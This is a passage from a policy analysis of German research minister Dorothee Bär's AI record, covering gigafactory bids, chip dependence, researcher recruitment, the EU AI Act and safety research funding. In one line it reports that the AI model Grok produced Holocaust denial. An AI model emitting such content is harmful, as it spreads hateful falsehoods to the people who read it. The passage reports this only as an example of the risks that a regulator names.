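By then, there were fewer German contenders. Seyfferth (2026), citing *Handelsblatt*, reported on 4 December that Vodafone and Ionos had left Hochtief's AI consortium. The news had come out the day before, on the deadline for Lot 2, when *Bericht* (2026) still described Hochtief's application as planned. Telekom had not decided whether to invest by 11 November. It was examining a larger commitment in Bavaria with partners, and Höttges said that Telekom would build there if it built at all.

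Germany could still win a site, perhaps more than one. Blue Swan, Schwarz Digits and Polarise had shown interest, and the extra two months for Lot 1 give hesitant companies time to find partners. North Rhine-Westphalia said in July that it was in talks with two consortia and would support either if it decided to bid. But Bär's confidence in "powerful" German applications looked less justified in December than it had in the summer.

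The AI roadmap of May 2026 called for a German gigafactory to start operating in early 2028, a date that is harder to meet. When the call opened, EuroHPC expected to choose the winners in early 2027, and an operator then has up to 18 months from signing the contract to start operating. A consortium that signed in spring 2027 could therefore open in autumn 2028 and still meet its contract. Euronews' *Für neue KI-Generation* (2026) gave mid-2028 as the EU's target even before the two extensions.

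### American chips

Another objection in Stan's summary of the gigafactory plan was that "the chips remain American". This is hard to dispute for the near future. Telekom's Munich centre runs on Nvidia's Blackwell chips, and Bavaria's planned supercomputer Blue Lion will use the next Nvidia generation. The rules of the call allow consortia to buy hardware from Europe or from "like-minded" countries. The Commission has also signed letters of intent with the American suppliers AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm to secure access to their products, according to *EU launches AI gigafactories call to boost Europe's computing capacity*. The German government agreed its own declaration of intent with Nvidia in October 2026. Such declarations rarely oblige anyone to buy or deliver anything, but this one would be hard to present as a step towards independence from American suppliers.

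The government replies that it never promised such independence. Under the conditions known in August 2025, only legal entities based in the EU could operate a gigafactory. The government argued that the new centres would serve European customers who want more security and trustworthiness than competitors offer, and that this would add to Europe's digital sovereignty. The EU also hopes to encourage European suppliers. Consortia may reserve part of their procurement for European start-ups, and ITPro reported hopes that this would eventually lead to AI processors designed and made in Europe.

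A company that rents computing power from an American cloud provider depends on that provider every day for access and data protection, and could be cut off overnight. A European operator that has bought American chips depends on the manufacturer mainly for more chips, new software and spare parts, so an export ban would hurt it slowly.

Even so, AI chips become outdated within a few years, so a gigafactory would have to keep buying from the same suppliers. The Agenda aims to avoid one-sided dependence, and by that standard three suppliers are not much better than one if all three are subject to the same government. Competition between AMD, Nvidia and Qualcomm might protect European buyers from high prices, but not from decisions by the US government. Gigafactories would give Germany more sovereignty over its data and over who may use its computers, but they would do little for now to reduce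 its dependence on these chip suppliers, and buying several hundred thousand chips might even deepen it.

### The 1,000 Heads Plus Programme

Germany also needs people who can develop AI on these computers, and here too the government is looking abroad. In July 2025 it began the 1,000 Heads Plus Programme, also called the Global Minds Initiative, which aims to bring more than 1,000 additional researchers to Germany, from established "stars" to younger "talents". The programme covers all subjects, and the participating research organisations select the researchers.

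The German government told the Greens that the programme had made 286 awards by April 2026. About a third of the recipients, roughly 95 people, had started work in Germany. The gap is not alarming in itself, since researchers have to give notice, find housing and often move a family. If awards continued at the same rate, the programme would reach 1,000 awards in early 2028.

It is harder to check whether the 286 were "additional". German research organisations recruited foreigners long before Bär became minister, so some of them would presumably have come anyway. To find out how many, the government would have to compare total recruitment from abroad before and after July 2025 rather than just count awards.

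The Greens also asked how the recipients were distributed across the Agenda's six key technologies. The government answered by broad scientific field instead:

| Field | Awards | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Life sciences | 99 | 35% |
| Natural sciences | 91 | 32% |
| Engineering | 62 | 22% |
| Humanities and social sciences | 34 | 12% |

The government sees a "clear connection" between these figures and the Agenda's fields of the future. That is plausible for biotechnology, given the number of life scientists, but the table is almost useless for assessing AI. Its four fields are the same as those of the German Research Foundation (DFG), the country's main funding body for university research, which counts computer science as engineering. If the ministry followed that scheme, most specialists in AI methods are among the 62 engineers, along with mechanical engineers and materials scientists. Mathematicians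 who work on machine learning would appear under natural sciences, and biologists who use AI to study proteins under life sciences.

The government's answer on skilled workers has the same problem. The Greens asked how many specialists in mathematics, computing, science and technology Germany had gained for the key technologies through funding programmes and easier immigration. The government replied that 153 of the 286 awards had gone to natural scientists and engineers. It gave no number for computer scientists, although the organisations that chose the recipients must know what each one works on.

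## Her statements on AI regulation, the EU AI Act and risk

The EU AI Act, a 2024 regulation that sets duties according to risk, covers the AI models that German researchers and companies build or use. The Act bans a few uses, such as social scoring. High-risk uses, for example in hiring or medical devices, are allowed but require measures such as risk management, documentation and human oversight. Companies must tell people who are talking to a chatbot that it is one, and most other AI systems are subject to almost no duties. Since August 2025, developers of general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind ChatGPT, have had to document them and respect copyright, and developers of the most powerful ones must also assess and reduce serious risks. Most of the remaining rules were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amendment called the Digital Omnibus came into force on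 27 July. It postponed the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (July 2026). Other parts of the Act still took effect in August, as Bergt (2026) reported in *Neue Regeln für künstliche Intelligenz*.

### Who enforces the Act in Germany

Member states had until 2 August 2025 to name the authorities that would enforce the Act. Germany missed the deadline because the previous coalition had collapsed in late 2024, according to Science Media Center's *KI-Regulierung und deutsche Umsetzung des AI Act*. The digital ministry presented a draft law in September 2025. The Bundestag scheduled the government's bill for 11 June 2026, according to Hausding's *Abstimmung über die Verordnung über künstliche Intelligenz* (2026). The bill was on the agenda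 of the Bundesrat, the chamber of the federal states, on 10 July, according to Land Hamburg's *Abstimmverhalten des Landes Hamburg in der 1067. Sitzung des Bundesrates* (2026).

The Bundesrat cleared the law that day, almost a year after the EU deadline. It centralizes supervision of AI products at the Bundesnetzagentur, the federal regulator for energy and telecommunications. The TÜV-Verband, an association of testing companies, welcomed this in a press release in Mittelstand Cafe's *KI-MIG* (2026) and asked the government to set up the new authority's procedures quickly. The association's members have a commercial interest in those procedures because they test and certify products, but the request is reasonable.

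According to the expert commission EFI, the September draft would also have the Bundesnetzagentur handle complaints, act as the contact point for the European Commission and house a centre for difficult legal questions. Specialised authorities such as BaFin, the financial regulator, would remain responsible for their own fields. The EFI could not tell how much freedom these authorities would have, or whether the Bundesnetzagentur would get enough staff.

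Bär's ministry does not lead on AI regulation, because Merz's decree of May 2025 gave the AI Act to Wildberger. She can argue about the Act in cabinet like any other minister, but she does not write the German rules. When the Greens asked the BMFTR in spring 2026 which laws it was planning, the federal government listed five, covering the freedom of research institutes, student grants, research data, "innovation freedom" and fixed-term academic contracts.

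### What she has said about rules

Her sharpest statements on digital rules concern data protection and date from 2018, the year she became Minister of State. In March, shortly before she took office, she told the tabloid *Bild* that Germany had data protection "like in the 18th century" and needed a "smart data culture", above all for companies. In December she told *Welt am Sonntag* that strict privacy law was blocking progress in health care, and that Germany should delete some rules and relax others.

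She supported some regulation and pushed for a clearer law on influencers, but she was much less prominent on the Commission's AI plans. The Commission published a white paper on AI in February 2020 and its draft AI Act in April 2021, both while she was in the Chancellery, but the ministries were responsible for negotiating such laws.

As research minister, Bär has talked more about bureaucracy than about AI law. On 15 May 2025, nine days after taking office, she spoke in the Bundestag's debate on Merz's government statement (Bär, 2025, *Rede der Bundesministerin für Forschung, Technologie und Raumfahrt, Dorothee Bär*). She promised more freedom for innovation in how the state awards grants, in access to research data, and in *Reallabore*, test environments where people can try out a technology under special rules. She wanted the test environments for breakthroughs in AI, among other things.

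The AI Act itself provides for such test environments in the member states, so this was not a demand to weaken it. Her main vehicle was the planned innovation freedom act, which has moved slowly. In spring 2026 the Greens pointed out that it was still missing from the ministry's list of bills. The federal government explained that a bill normally appears there once formal talks with other ministries and the consultation of states and associations have begun, so this one had presumably not reached that stage.

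The same answer casts some doubt on the campaign against bureaucracy. The Greens asked whether the ministry had carried out more than two "practice checks", in which officials review a rule with the people who have to follow it. It had carried out no more since May 2025. The EFI considers such checks a better way to cut regulation than fixed quotas for abolishing rules. The ministry had, however, simplified some of its own procedures, for example by using more lump sums in grants and, in suitable programmes, drawing lots between equally good applications.

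Opening question time in the Bundestag on 8 October 2025, Bär (2025) said that Germany wanted to lead in AI and the other key technologies, and that much would be gained if researchers and companies could simply get on with more. She proposed doing this by cutting bureaucracy but did not name a particular rule to cut. When Bär (2026) opened another question time on 22 April 2026, she talked about the Artemis moon mission, a quantum satellite, fusion, biotechnology and women's health, but did not mention AI. These openings last only a few minutes and come before members ask their questions, so they show little more than what she wants to advertise.

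None of these three speeches mentions the AI Act, so none takes a position on the delay, although the Commission's Omnibus proposal had been public for five months by April 2026. Her colleagues' views on the delay cannot be assumed to be hers.

She also did not ask in them for a wider research exemption, perhaps because the Act already has a generous one. According to TU Dresden's *Auswirkungen der KI-Verordnung auf die Forschung* (2025), the Act does not apply to AI systems and models developed solely for scientific research and development. A model that a university team builds only for its own studies is therefore exempt.

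The exemption is less helpful for Bär's main goal for research. In May 2025 she called for getting results out of the laboratory and into German value chains, under the English slogan "From Lab to Life". The Act applies once a company puts a research model on the market. Her policy depends on that step, so she has good reason to care how complicated it is, even if another ministry is in charge of the law.

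In an answer to the Greens that Bär's ministry drafted, the Bundesregierung (2025) wrote that it had taken an active part in negotiating conclusions that the Council of the EU approved on 23 May 2025. The conclusions call for a strategy that spreads AI in science while remaining ethical, sustainable, inclusive and centred on people. The government also wrote that the EU should act only where this brings real European added value. The answer is written on behalf of the government, so it is weak evidence of Bär's personal view.

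### Which risks she names

In her May 2025 speech, Bär said the time for fretting, running things down, small-mindedness, half measures and "Bloß-kein-Risiko-Eingehen" (roughly, avoiding risk at all costs) was over.

However, the line was a call for Germans to try new things that might fail, not a comment on AI safety. She had just described Germany's zero growth and its struggle to keep up in many future technologies, and she mentioned AI only afterwards, in the list of six key technologies. She saw falling behind as the greater danger, and in her view it was massively endangering the economy, the German way of life and "above all our sovereignty".

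Her October 2026 remarks, which were about AI, are harder to defend. On the 20th, as company bosses gathered in Berlin for an international investment summit, she told ARD's breakfast programme *Morgenmagazin*, "We must tell the AI story much more positively," according to an AFP report in Unternehmen-Heute, *Bundesforschungsministerin Bär fordert "positivere Erzählung" von KI*. She said that there had always been upheavals and that things had always carried on in the end. She added that silent film had once demonstrated against sound film too.

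The comparison works less well than she probably intended. Her point is that cinema flourished after the arrival of sound. But the protesters included the musicians who accompanied silent films, and they were right about their own prospects, since sound film put most of them out of that job. If AI follows the same pattern, the economy may well do fine while many people have a justified complaint, and a more positive story would not help them much.

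Bär plainly names two risks, dependence on others and lost competitiveness. She acknowledges job losses only indirectly, as a passing upheaval. Neither her three speeches nor the AFP report mentions the misuse of AI, such as for fraud or cyberattacks, or the possibility that people could lose control of very capable systems. Her spending is a better test than her speeches of how seriously she takes these dangers, because a minister can take a danger seriously without mentioning it in public.

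### Does her ministry fund safety research?

The BMFTR funds some research relevant to AI safety but does not appear to have a large programme under that name. None of the eight AI measures that the Bundesregierung counted as started in April 2026 has safety as its main subject, though the programmes for AI in the public interest and for new AI methods may include projects on making AI reliable.

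According to the Bundesregierung's December 2025 answer on AI in science, the government is spending about 25 million euros between 2021 and 2027 on the Konrad Zuse Schools, three graduate schools for AI that Bär's predecessors started. One of them, relAI in Munich, specialises in reliable AI. The answer also mentions "Reasonable Artificial Intelligence", a research cluster at the Technical University of Darmstadt that began seven years of funding in January 2026. It won the funding through the excellence strategy, a competition open to every subject that the federal government and the states fund jointly.

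The Greens also asked how the government divides its funding between research on AI methods and the use of AI in other sciences. Safety research would mostly fall into the first group. The government agreed that the distinction makes sense but gave no figures, saying that so many projects now use AI that it cannot separate them clearly. That is plausible for work such as a biologist's use of AI to analyse images, but less convincing for research on AI itself, which a ministry with specialist AI programmes ought to be able to count at least roughly.

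One reasonable argument against a separate safety programme is that researchers can study reliability within projects on medicine or robotics, where they know what a failure would look like. But if safety research is spread across dozens of grants, nobody can say how much Germany spends on it or whether anyone is working on the least commercial questions, such as how to keep control of systems more capable than today's.

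### The case for her emphasis, and the case against

The best support for Bär comes from the EFI, whose 2026 report argues that excessive caution has drawbacks. According to the commission, worries about the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, delayed some German research models by several months. Their developers then released them only under a research licence, which rules out commercial use. Meanwhile, American companies successfully sell models in Europe that were trained without following the GDPR. The EFI calls this almost absurd, and it is hard to disagree.

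The EFI wants the EU to adapt the GDPR so that developers can train general models more easily. For generative AI, it suggests going further and allowing the use of data in principle, as long as nobody abuses it. Current law prohibits processing personal data unless an exception applies. The EFI also quotes the lawyer Härting, who expects the exceptions in the European Commission's Omnibus proposal to be so complicated that cautious advisers will tell companies to avoid specially protected personal data altogether.

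The EFI advised the government to use the Omnibus negotiations to push for further simplification of the AI Act. Technical standards were late, so companies feared they would not have time to apply them. Some of the Act's duties also overlapped with other digital laws. The delay the EU has since adopted addresses the late standards more than the overlap.

This is close to what Bär said about data protection in 2018. But the EFI specifies which rules cause trouble and how to change them, while her recent speeches are mostly about attitude. A more positive view of AI doesn't help a company that is unsure whether it may train a model on web pages. It needs a lawyer or a clearer law. The federal government confirmed in December 2025 that her ministry's planned research data act contains no special rule for AI.

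Bär also told the *Morgenmagazin* that AI would triumph in Germany if people used it, and that the country's small and medium-sized companies had the greatest potential in the world. The evidence for this is mixed. Eurostat figures in the EFI report show that 26.0 percent of German companies with at least ten employees used AI in 2025, up from 11.6 percent two years earlier. Among those with 10 to 49 employees, the share was 23.1 percent, against an EU average of 17.0 percent. However, the survey counts a company as an AI user even if it only uses a chatbot.

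Denmark reached 42.0 percent, Finland 37.8 and Sweden 35.0. Companies there are subject to the same AI Act and GDPR, so EU rules alone cannot explain why Germany trails. National authorities may interpret the rules differently, which the EFI wants to change. If attitudes explain part of the gap, that supports Bär's campaign for a better story, but skills and the general state of digitalisation seem at least as likely to be causes.

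By contrast, the Green members of parliament Ayşe Asar, Andrea Lübcke and Claudia Müller argued in the question that led to the December 2025 answer that responsible use of AI in science depends on governance, training and trust. They also called for research that serves the common good and protects fundamental rights. They cited an international survey in which 58 percent of researchers used AI tools, but only about a third reported that their institution had good governance structures for AI and 27 percent felt sufficiently trained. On this view, AI use is growing quickly without any help from politicians, but support such as governance and training is missing.

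The same survey casts some doubt on Bär's theory that Germany needs a better story. Only 37 percent of researchers in Germany saw AI as an opportunity, compared with 68 percent in China, which fits her diagnosis. But the share in the United States was just 29 percent, yet American companies lead the field. Enthusiasm is evidently not a precondition for success, though the survey does not settle the matter because it covers researchers rather than managers or the public.

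The government replied to the Greens that universities and research institutes decide for themselves how to use AI. It added that the Wissenschaftsrat, a council that advises the federal government and the states on science, would set up a working group on AI in research in early 2026. German universities do have this autonomy, and the states are responsible for them. But a research minister can pay for training and for studies of what goes wrong without interfering with that autonomy.

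The EFI agrees with Bär on simplification but names more dangers than she does. It shares her concern about dependence and adds weak cybersecurity and threats to European values, such as Holocaust denial by Grok, the model of Elon Musk's company xAI. It also reports that members of the European Parliament and civil society groups feared the Omnibus would weaken fundamental rights in the name of simplification.

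The final Omnibus tightened the law in one respect by adding a ban on "nudification" apps, which use AI to produce fake nude images of people. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, as the European Commission (December 2026) announced in *AI Act ban on nudification apps starts applying*. The comparison with silent film does not cover the real harm that victims of these apps have suffered.
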